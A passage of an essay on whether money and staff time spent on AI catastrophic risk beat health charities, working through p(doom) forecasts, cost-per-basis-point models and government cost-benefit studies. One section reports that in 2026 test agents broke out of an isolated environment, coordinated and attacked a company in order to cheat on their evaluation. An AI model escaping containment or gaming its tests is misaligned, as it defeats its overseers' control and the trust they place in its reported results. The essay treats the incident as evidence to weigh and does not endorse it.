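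Aryeh Englander, who studies AI risk assessment, replied on AI Snake Oil, the blog that published the original essay, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. This seems right, though it doesn't establish that restrictions are worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about legitimacy applies more strongly to a government that limits what people may do than to a donor who spends her own money. If every forecast the donor finds credible is on the same side of the break-even probability, the forecasts' unreliability doesn't change her decision.

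Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety. Their model covers what humanity as a whole should be willing to pay. A funder with another good use for the same dollar still needs to estimate the probability, as the superforecasters' row in the table shows.

### What the 2026 breaches should change

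In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises an outside investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to cheat on it.

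The alarming reading is that agents coordinated on a large scale against the wishes of the people running them, during a test that was supposed to be contained, and that more capable systems might do the same with higher stakes. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The reassuring reading is that the agents were trying to get a better test score, people found out, and OpenAI promised closer monitoring and paused some training. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the optimists' general argument that people usually fix problems as they emerge and that AI would still need humans to build things in the physical world.

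Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can express both readings:

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\times\frac{P(\text{breaches, if a catastrophe is coming})}{P(\text{breaches})}$$

The top of the fraction can't exceed 1, so *p* can rise by a factor of at most 1 divided by how likely the breaches seemed beforehand. Someone who gave them an 80% chance can raise *p* by at most a quarter, such as from 5% to 6.25%. Someone who gave them 10% could raise it up to tenfold. A tenfold rise would take the superforecasters' 0.38% to 3.8% and cut the cost per life from $250,000 to about $25,000 at an elasticity of 0.01. The breaches should therefore raise *p* much more for sceptics who were surprised by them than for people who had predicted them.

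Observing breaches like these can also lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Suppose they had a 90% chance of happening overall but only a 60% chance if a catastrophe was coming, because the worst disasters tend to arrive without warning. Observing them would then lower a 5% estimate to 3.3%.

The 2022 tournament and the December 2024 survey came too early to reflect any of this. The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But "major risk" is not a probability of death, and without a similar poll from before July, nobody can tell how much the breaches changed researchers' minds.

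## How much extra money or staff time lowers catastrophic risk

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe, the funder would still need to know how far her money could lower it. This elasticity, *e*, is the least measured input in the calculation. No trial can compare a world that has a safety laboratory with one that doesn't, so if no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether the laboratory prevented one.

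### Estimating without trials

NunoSempere reviews ten ways to evaluate spending meant to lower catastrophic risk. A trial could measure an intermediate result instead of the risk itself, such as whether lobbying leads to new safety laws. But most projects are one of a kind, so the samples would be tiny. Training fellowships are easier to study because they admit a new group every year. An evaluator could compare applicants who narrowly got in with applicants who narrowly missed, and count how many in each group go on to do safety research. That would show whether the fellowship affects people's careers, but the evaluator still wouldn't know whether their work lowers the risk.

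Another method is to multiply the chances of each step a project needs to succeed. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 10% chance of producing a new way to control AI systems, companies have a 20% chance of adopting it, and using it would prevent 1% of catastrophes. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the grant lowers it by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 5%, or a tenth of a basis point, at a cost of $10 million per basis point. These numbers are invented, and errors in them multiply. If each of the four is three times too high, the true cost is $810 million per basis point.

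NunoSempere also suggests lowering an estimate in proportion to the number of people needed for success, so that they don't all take credit for the same reduction in risk. He advises against scoring projects on a checklist, because a project with twice the points may not do twice the good, and he would use expert intuition only in moderation. Most published estimates of what it costs to lower risk by a basis point still come from intuition.

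### Published prices for a basis point

Linch's figure of $100 million to $1 billion is the best known. In the forum thread *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), Linch says he based it on a single project, which he declined to name. Over a few years, people had gone from opposing the project to wanting to fund it, without much new evidence, and he worked backwards from that. He then raised the figure twice, once in case he was too optimistic about the project and once because he expected funders to have more money in future.

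The range reflects both what a basis point of risk reduction costs and, at least as much, what funders should be willing to pay for it. Linch was comfortable with paying $100 million for work that had a well-supported estimate of reducing risk by one basis point, and would go to $300 million for an urgent grant. At $1 billion he leaned towards not funding the work yet, and far above $10 billion he was opposed. In 2022 he added that the numbers were "very not robust", that the true cost was more likely to be higher than lower, and that he worried about other people building on them. NunoSempere mentions an unpublished document in which Thomas Kwa prices many kinds of projects by working back from Linch's figure, so any agreement between Kwa's prices and Linch's would not be independent evidence.

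Another commenter in the thread calculated a cost of $34 million to $340 million per basis point. The commenter started from someone else's guess that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global-health grants, and worked out what a basis point would have to cost for that to be true, but called this the wrong method. It is circular for the funder because it assumes the answer to the comparison she is trying to make. The fund closed in August 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders.

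NunoSempere's two limits, the $5.4 million target and the $3 billion ceiling, do not estimate what spending achieves either. The target comes from dividing all the community's money by all the risk, and the ceiling comes from an imagined project with 10 million to 100 million workers. Even if these methods are accepted, both figures are uncertain, with ranges of $1.5 million to $13.2 million for the target and $400 million to $23 billion for the ceiling.

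His model of the whole AI safety field is at least based on work that people have done. He guesses that 300 to 10,000 people have lowered the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points so far, and assumes that each has worked for 3 to 7 years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. Dividing the total cost by the risk removed gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million.

The table compares these prices with the break-even price of $4.1 billion per basis point, or $5,000 per life. The costs per life are conversions that count only the 8.2 billion people alive today.

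| Figure | Price per basis point | Cost per life | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere's field model | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $2 to $1,500 | A guess at the risk removed so far |
| NunoSempere's target | $5.4 million | $7 | All the community's money for all the risk |
| Forum reply | $34 million to $340 million | $41 to $415 | An assumed advantage over health grants |
| Linch | $100 million to $1 billion | $120 to $1,200 | One unnamed project, then gut feeling |
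| NunoSempere's ceiling | $3 billion | $3,700 | An imagined worldwide effort |

Every price per basis point is below the break-even line, some by a factor of more than 700. But this is weak evidence for catastrophe work, as the field model shows. With 3,000 people working for five years at $110,000 a year per person, all within NunoSempere's ranges, the field has cost $1.65 billion. It has then done better than the health charities if it removed more than 0.4 of a basis point (0.004%) of risk. His lowest value for the reduction is 0.01%, so at that cost his choice of range guarantees a favourable result. He chose 0.01% because he thought the reduction was not completely insignificant. A sceptic who thinks the field has removed 0.001% gets $16.5 billion per basis point, four times the break-even line, and no data could show that she is wrong.

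If all of NunoSempere's inputs were at their most pessimistic values, the field would have spent $10.5 billion to remove one basis point of risk. His published range is narrower because the inputs are unlikely to all be that bad at once. SoGive, which commissioned the work, doubts several of them. It suspects that the field is smaller than he assumed, that careers have been shorter and that the reduction in risk may be larger, all of which would lower the cost per basis point. It also suspects that each person costs more, which would raise it.

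Expected value depends on the average number of basis points per dollar, which in the field model works out to about $7.4 million per basis point. The model's *mean* price is about $94 billion per basis point, 23 times the break-even line, so a quick reader could draw the opposite conclusion from the same model. The median is only $26.7 million. A few simulated cases in which the field achieved almost nothing have enormous prices, which raise the mean. For example, if a basis point is equally likely to cost $1 million or $1 billion, the average price is about $500 million, but $1 million buys about half a basis point in expectation, or about $2 million per basis point.

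### From dollars to hours of work

The same model can also estimate the effect of staff time. If 3,000 people removed 1% of risk over five years, they did 15,000 person-years of work for 100 basis points. Each basis point therefore took 150 person-years, or 300,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. Each year of work would have saved about 5,500 lives in expectation, or nearly three an hour. At the pessimistic end, 10,000 people worked for seven years, or 70,000 person-years, to remove one basis point. A year of work then saved about 12 lives in expectation, or one per roughly 170 hours.

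These conversions count only people alive today, but even the lower figure is high compared with most work on present harms. In the favourable case, the hypothetical review of the Dutch benefit system cost $116,000 per life-equivalent. At the Dutch agency's cost of about $97,000 per post, a year of work on the review gains about 0.8 life-equivalents. But an employer who pays a safety researcher $150,000 could instead give that sum to the health charities and save about 30 lives, more than twice the 12.

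All of these figures are averages over past work, but the analyst would be the next person to join. Early work probably achieved more per year, because the first people in a field can choose the easiest problems. Suppose every doubling of the total work done lowers risk by the same number of basis points, and the field lowered risk by 100 basis points as its total grew from 150 to 15,000 person-years. Each doubling then removed about 15 basis points. Removing the next basis point would take roughly 700 person-years, compared with an average of about 150 so far, so the average overstates the next person's contribution nearly fivefold.

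### The next person hired

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) models the effect of one extra recruit. Hazem was a first-year university student choosing between safety research and starting a company to earn money for charity. He assumes that each doubling of research effort lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5%, the low end of a guess by a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum. He also assumes that the recruit has 3.6 working years before AI becomes capable enough to end her career, and that she does 0.3 of an average researcher's work for the first two years and 0.7 after that. She therefore adds the equivalent of 1.7 years of an average researcher's work to the field's 15,000.

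In Hazem's model, this does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. But the model counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only the 8.2 billion alive today lowers the figure to around $460,000 a year. Hazem also used a 0.75% probability of catastrophe, which he credited to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its actual figure was 25%. Hazem left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply.

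The 5% per doubling matters more than the mistaken probability, because so little supports it. It can be converted to an elasticity:

$$e=-\log_2(1-0.05)\approx 0.074$$

This is seven times the highest elasticity in the earlier tables, but Hazem's doubling refers to all the research ever done, not to one year's spending. If the field has accumulated five years of work at its present size, 1% more spending this year adds only 0.2% to the total, so the elasticity for a year's spending is about 0.015. With spending of $1 billion a year and the surveyed researchers' 5% risk over a century, the cost per life would then be about $16,000 instead of $24,000. Applying Hazem's full elasticity to a year's spending would lower the cost to about $3,200, less than the health charities' cost per life. Research that stays useful would lower the risk in later years as well, so the true cost on Hazem's assumption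 is probably between $3,200 and $16,000.

Hazem multiplies his recruit's contribution by 30%, because somebody else might have done the job almost as well. He calls this a judgement and supports it with figures from MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers. Applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold each year, but the number of trained people at work in the field grows 1.25-fold. These figures could equally support a multiplier below 30%. If applicants are increasing faster than jobs, an employer who loses one good candidate probably has another. The recruit matters more if employers can't find anyone suitable, or if she creates a job, for example by founding an organisation.

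Personal fit can change the result by a similar amount. Hazem cites a study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output. On average, they produced 0.3 times the overall mean, while the other half produced 1.7 times the mean, nearly six times as much. The gap may be wider in safety research, where NunoSempere thinks a few exceptional people could account for most of the impact. An analyst who would be in the top half of benefit auditors but the bottom half of safety researchers should therefore not use the average for either field.

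No study seems to have measured how well specialists in fairness or fraud do after moving to work on catastrophic AI risk. Some of the skills look similar. Someone who has tested a benefits algorithm for hidden bias knows how to design a test the developers did not expect, and a fraud investigator is used to opponents who change their methods when they notice they are being watched. Both have probably had to persuade an institution to act on bad news. But they usually work from records of real victims, which research on catastrophic risk does not have, and neither job requires experience training large models.

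Hazem's productivity figures give a rough idea of how much work the analyst would lose by moving. Suppose she now works at 0.8 of the average for her field and would start again as a beginner. Over four years she would do the equivalent of 2 average years of safety work (2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7) instead of 3.2 average years of fairness work. The move is worthwhile only if an average year of safety work does at least 1.6 times as much good as an average year of fairness work. This threshold is lower if half of her skills transfer, and higher if her current employer can't replace her but the safety laboratory could easily have hired someone else. The field model puts the ratio far above 1.6, so for most specialists the decision depends on whether they believe the model's numbers.

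### Counting research instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety's models measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years, not basis points. One unit is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on making AI systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. The models adjust for other kinds of people and work. For example, compared with a research scientist's year, a professor's year counts ten times as much and an engineer's or PhD student's year counts a tenth as much. The table shows estimates from *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*.

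| Programme | Cost | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9 million | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| A PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 35 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 140 |
| A research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 340 |

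The scientist in the table produces 84 research years in one calendar year. This figure is based on the assumption that the grant goes to someone ten times as able as the average researcher and moves her from irrelevant work to studying hidden behaviours planted in an AI model, a topic that counts ten times as much as the standard one. Multiplying the two factors of ten gives 100, before adjustments. If she is only twice as able as the average researcher, the programme yields 34 research years per $1 million instead of 170, about the same as for the PhD student.

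Timing has an even larger effect. In the model, research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, on the argument that early researchers shape a young field. A year of work done eight years from now therefore counts for about a sixth of a year done today. The undergraduate stipends produce 18,000 research years per $1 million before adjustments for delay, changes in productivity and people leaving the field, and 340 afterwards. Someone who thinks useful safety research has to wait for more advanced AI would instead value later research more. The models' builders say they put in most assumptions after "a short moment of thought" and later revised them for consistency.

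A companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), covers a prize, a workshop and a social event at a machine-learning conference. It estimates that the social event, which cost $5,200, produced 29,000 research years per $1 million, 170 times as many as hiring the scientist. Almost all of this comes from assuming that an evening's conversation very slightly changed what many researchers worked on for years afterwards. Even if the estimate is correct, a funder couldn't spend $1 million on conference socials and get the same return per dollar.

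Research years help a funder choose between a student group and a summer course, but to compare either with work on present harms, she also needs to know how much a research year lowers catastrophic risk. At 170 research years per $1 million, the $4.1 billion that the health charities would need to save 820,000 lives pays for about 700,000 research years, which is equivalent to 8,200 years of work by exceptional scientists. Funding that research does more good than funding the health charities only if those 8,200 years are enough to lower the risk by one basis point. NunoSempere's ranges run from a few person-years to 70,000, so they don't settle whether it is enough. Research years also count only technical research, so a campaign for a safety law scores zero however much it lowers the risk.

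### How crowded the field is

Total spending is easier to find than elasticity, though it has grown very fast. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017. The funders that Manifund lists gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 totals are sums of Manifund's rows, so they count some money twice when one funder gives through another. The 2026 total also includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving for catastrophic risks in general, not all of it for AI, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by the start of November.

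The totals leave out governments and most company spending, such as $250 million worth of computing that Nvidia has promised to British researchers over five years. Adding these to *S* would raise the break-even probability, but the elasticity *e* would also have to change, because it measures the effect of a 1% increase in *S*. If *S* includes the laboratories' own safety teams as well as philanthropy, 1% is a larger sum and should achieve more. Using an elasticity estimated for a smaller *S* would make catastrophe work look more expensive than it is.

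People and institutions that own shares in AI companies may give more money to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In its base case, annual funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and it depends heavily on the value of private companies and on when the owners can sell. His definition of AI safety is much narrower than Manifund's. He counts $0.22 billion for 2025, well under half of Manifund's total, and his figure for 2027 is less than a quarter of what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026.

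The break-even probability rises in proportion to spending. The table is illustrative and assumes an elasticity of 0.01 throughout. Because the spending is annual, the probabilities are annual too.

| Yearly spending | Break-even against $5,000 per life | Break-even against $100,000 per life-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million (2017) | 0.002% | 0.0001% |
| $570 million (2025) | 0.14% | 0.007% |
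| $1.85 billion (2026) | 0.45% | 0.023% |
| $6.84 billion (Chuzeville's base case, 2028) | 1.7% | 0.083% |

The surveyed researchers' estimate of 5% over a century is about 0.05% a year. At 2017 spending, this was high enough for catastrophe work to beat the health charities. At 2025 and 2026 spending, it is too low for that, but still high enough for catastrophe work to beat a benefit programme at $100,000 per life-equivalent. At $6.84 billion a year, catastrophe work would do worse than the benefit programme too. Even Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year would no longer justify choosing catastrophe work over the health charities. Updating only the budget in a decade-old calculation that favoured AI safety could therefore reverse its conclusion.

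The table may overstate what money achieves in the later years, because it assumes that the field can use all of it. Chuzeville thinks the field could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion in 2028 and would not catch up until 2033, by which time about $20 billion would have gone unspent. An ordinary donation in 2028 would therefore have to wait. If it went unspent until 2033, it would not reduce the risk in the years between, which could be most of the risk. Money for training people or starting organisations would do more, because it would help the field spend the rest sooner.

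A new donor's dollar may still be worth more than the field's average dollar. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, claims in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it can usually offer outside donors projects 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal projects its own main funder pays for. Some projects, such as certain conservative policy groups, don't suit that funder. Others want most of their money to come from elsewhere, so a dollar from a new donor can let them accept another from the main funder. Coefficient Giving also admits that it was slow to expand its technical grants and is now catching up.

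If the advantage is real, the break-even probability for that donor is one-fifth to one-half of the figure in the table. At 2026 spending and $5,000 per life, it would be 0.09% to 0.23% a year, still above the surveyed researchers' 0.05%. Coefficient Giving has an interest in recruiting donors, and it made the claim before its own budget for catastrophic risks reached $1 billion. It also argues that the field is small relative to the danger, since philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work. That comparison shows neglect relative to climate change, but it doesn't measure how much an extra dollar would reduce the risk.

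### When safety work makes things worse

All the cost estimates so far are based on the assumption that safety work lowers the risk. In a comment on Hazem's model, Michael Dickens said its biggest omission was the possibility that safety work does net harm. He believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. For example, methods that make a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product. He is less sure that research on current models draws people away from harder problems with future ones.

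Research that lowers risk can do net harm if it speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI systems even slightly. Suppose a project removes one basis point of risk but brings those systems forward by a week. If each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point, losing the week adds about 1.9 basis points, so the project raises the risk overall. It lowers the risk only if it brings the systems forward by less than four days. Nobody could measure a change that small, so an evaluator could easily record the project as a success.

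Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI catastrophe, replied to Hazem that the hard part is making the effect positive at all. In his view, worthless research does harm because it takes up attention, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope. A safety test can also do harm by giving a company false confidence. Suppose a company has 100 dangerous models and, without the test, would hold back 30 out of caution. If the test catches only 25 and the company releases everything that passes, it releases 75 dangerous models instead of 70.

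Hazem suggested allowing for this by assuming a 90% chance that doubling the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8% instead of 10%, which raises the break-even probability by about a quarter. The correction is small because he assumed that harm was unlikely and no larger than the benefit. In the earlier example, a 40% chance of harm raised the break-even probability fivefold.

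Dickens thinks that adjusting such inputs matters less than understanding what went wrong. He would advise people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why earlier work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. A funder can ask a laboratory for the same explanation before paying for its work. NunoSempere suggests choosing work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, although even this could draw attention to how powerful AI is. Spending on present harms can also create false comfort, as when a careless audit helps keep a faulty benefit system in use. But that harm is limited to the people the system judges, and their appeals and complaints may eventually expose the mistake.

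## Government cost-benefit studies, and what passing them shows

Economists who have estimated how much governments should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe put the figure at hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars. They usually judge the spending by the value of a statistical life, a far easier standard to meet than the health charities' cost per life saved.

### Jones's trade between consumption and survival

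Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but he and two colleagues found in an earlier paper that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

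At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones reasons that if the danger arrives in 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income a year to avoid it could be appropriate. This estimate does not account for how effective the spending would be.

In his model, a typical American divides her income between consumption and safety spending for a number of years, after which a catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't. Safety spending makes her poorer now but more likely to survive and enjoy the rest of her life, so she should keep adding to it until another dollar would lower her well-being as much as raise it. The baseline puts no value on future generations.

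In slightly rearranged form, the risk that remains after spending a share *s* of GDP every year for *T* years is

$$\delta(s)=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi\,(1-\xi)^{Ts}\right]$$

Here *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. Jones sets *δ*₀ at 1%, *φ* and *ξ* at one half, and *T* at 10 years. Spending 10% of GDP a year for the decade adds up to one year's GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending another year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625%, and no amount would lower it below 0.5%.

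He values a 40-year-old's remaining life at $10 million and lowers this to $7.5 million at age 50, when she has fewer years left. Discounted at about 1% a year, the $7.5 million equals roughly 120 years of average American consumption.

With these inputs, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The optimum falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. More effective spending can also lower the optimum. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk, the optimum would be 12.5%, because less money would then be needed to remove most of that risk.

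Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The initial risk varied from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

### When zero spending is optimal

Spending nothing is optimal if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones approximates this condition as

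$$\xi\times T\times(\varphi\,\delta_0\times 120)<1$$

The term in brackets is the value, in years of consumption, of removing all the removable risk. At the baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1, so some spending is worthwhile.

Keeping the other inputs fixed and solving for *δ*₀ gives the risk below which zero spending is best:

$$\delta_0<\frac{1}{0.5\times10\times0.5\times120}\approx0.33\%$$

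The approximation is rough when *ξ* is as large as one half. The exact condition replaces *ξ* with −ln(1 − *ξ*), which is 0.693 instead of 0.5, and this lowers the threshold to about 0.24%. The surveyed researchers' 5% over a century is about 0.5% per decade, which is above both thresholds. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade, so on their forecast no spending is justified under the model.

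### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The March 2025 version of the model seems to have a units mistake that matters more than the approximation. The condition above multiplies the effect of the spending by *T*, because the spending lasts ten years, but it doesn't multiply the cost by *T*. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only 0.4 years of consumption at Jones's own value of life.

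The table repeats this check for other cases with a ten-year period. The first column of figures is from Jones, and the other two are recalculated from his inputs.

| Case | Optimal spending per year | Ten-year cost, in years of income | Value of the risk removed, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| Half the initial risk (0.5%) | 8.3% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
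| Twice the initial risk (2%) | 23.2% | 2.32 | 0.96 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.72 | 0.09 |

In every row, the spending costs more than twice what it is worth. Counting all ten years of cost raises the thresholds for zero spending from 0.33% to 3.3% with the approximation and from 0.24% to 2.4% without it. Both new thresholds are above Jones's 1% baseline, so the best choice at that baseline would be to spend nothing. A rough recalculation of the simulations gives zero spending in about four-fifths of the runs instead of a third.

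The approach still has some use. With the costs corrected, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year if the risk over the decade is 10%, the figure that the Anthropic researcher Hubinger regards as a minimum. A risk of about 2.6% would justify spending 1% of GDP a year. However, the result now depends much more on the forecast, and the surveyed researchers' median of 5% supports it only if most of that risk falls within the next couple of decades.

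In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers. In the United States alone, that is nearly $300 billion, more than 150 times what the funders Manifund listed expected to give in 2026. He told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

### A $400 billion package for Americans

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one large package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would pass a standard American cost-benefit test, not what level of spending would be best. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

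1. Their catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the transport department used at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The package costs money now, while the lives might be saved only at the end of the decade. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

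The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, and most of the assumptions behind this estimate are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even without counting the other 20%.

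The package passes by a smaller margin if the government values years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 for a year in good health, the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. Some analysts still use $50,000, which would halve the benefit to about $206 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider that figure outdated, and they claim only that many of the measures, not the whole package, would pass at $50,000.

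The result is weak evidence about AI in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, or 3%, of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs. Almost $300 billion is for pandemics, including about $122 billion for a network that would monitor water for new pathogens. The pandemic measures might be worth paying for even if there were no threat of a catastrophe on this scale. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures cost.

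The AI part of the spending can be tested separately. If cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, $10 billion of AI work passes if it lowers that risk by about 0.15 of a basis point. To match the health charities, it would have to save 2 million lives in expectation, which requires a reduction of four basis points, about 26 times as much. Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1% per decade. The work would therefore have to remove roughly 0.15% of the decade's AI risk to pass the American test, and nearly 4% to match the health charities.

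Ten billion dollars over a decade is also only $1 billion a year. Manifund's funders already expected to give more than that in 2026, though not all of it for AI, so the next dollar probably funds less promising work than Shulman and Thornley had in mind.

### Paying to remove a 1% risk

Growiec and Prettner ask how much of its consumption humanity should be willing to give up, every year forever, to be certain of avoiding an AI catastrophe. In one of their cases, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone as soon as it takes over the main decisions in the economy. If people survive the takeover, there is a 1% chance that they can't correct its goals later and go extinct after 50 years.

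Even these small risks justify giving up at least 10% of consumption a year at every growth and discount rate tested. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the figure is about 25%, partly because AI makes everyone very rich if nothing goes wrong, so extinction would destroy far more than it would today. With growth of 5%, the figure is about 15%.

These figures assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption. If people are more averse to risk than that, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would usually prefer not to build such an AI at all. In their main example she would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for the faster growth. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but this doesn't match their own results table.)

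All of these figures are what the planner would pay to remove the risk completely, which no programme on offer can do. To remove an immediate 10% risk, she would keep only 12.5% of consumption in each year. By the same formula, she would keep 0.125^0.1, or 81%, to remove an immediate 1% risk, giving up 19%. Removing a hundredth of that 1% risk is worth only about 0.2% of consumption. A safety programme that achieved this much and cost 10% of consumption would therefore cost about 50 times what it was worth to her, even though she would pay 19% to remove the whole 1% risk.

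Growiec and Prettner don't estimate what safety spending achieves, so their result can't yield a cost per life saved. They may well be right that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but that conclusion also depends on some available project lowering the risk at a reasonable price.

### The assumption about effectiveness

Jones does include the effectiveness of spending, but he assumes it instead of estimating it. Before the full model, he gives a shorter calculation with an elasticity of 0.01, which he calls plausible. Multiplying this by a 1% risk and a value of life equal to 180 years of consumption gives a suggested spending level of 1.8% of GDP. In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari puts two question marks over the step that uses the 0.01.

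The full model gives a very different elasticity, which is 0.275 at the baseline optimum but nearly zero at small budgets. At the $1.85 billion a year that Manifund's funders expected to give, Jones's risk function implies an elasticity of about 0.0002, because in that function the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion. Early work is usually the cheapest, so the function probably understates what small budgets can achieve. It may also overstate what large budgets can achieve, because no one has explained what trillions of dollars of safety work would consist of.

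Lashkari makes a related point about the comparison with Covid-19. People could see who was dying, and the cost of staying at home was fairly clear, but with AI it isn't obvious what the government would be buying. Most safety measures that researchers propose also affect how companies develop AI, so their full cost includes any useful products that arrive later or never. In Jones's model, a country can buy safety without changing AI development.

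*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) is a forum post about Jones's paper. One reader of the post asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The reader also worried that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, since many people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. None of Jones's 10 million simulations covers this possibility, because the least effective spending in them has no effect on the risk.

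Lashkari suggests that a government might also dislike not knowing the odds, and so plan for the worst estimate it finds credible. This could raise or lower spending, because the effectiveness of spending is uncertain as well as the size of the risk. Planning for a 10% risk instead of 0.5% seems to favour spending more. But if the worst credible case is a 10% risk that money can't reduce at all, a government that plans only for that case should spend nothing on reducing it.

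Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in the ways we are unsure about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. By their estimates, the decade's total risk is about 1.85%, so a 0.1-point cut removes about one-twentieth of it and their preferred 0.5-point cut removes more than a quarter. At $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, the package needs a cut of at least 0.062 points to pass. If the true cut is only a tenth of the 0.1 points they call a low bar, the package falls far short of that threshold.

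### Asteroids and free riders

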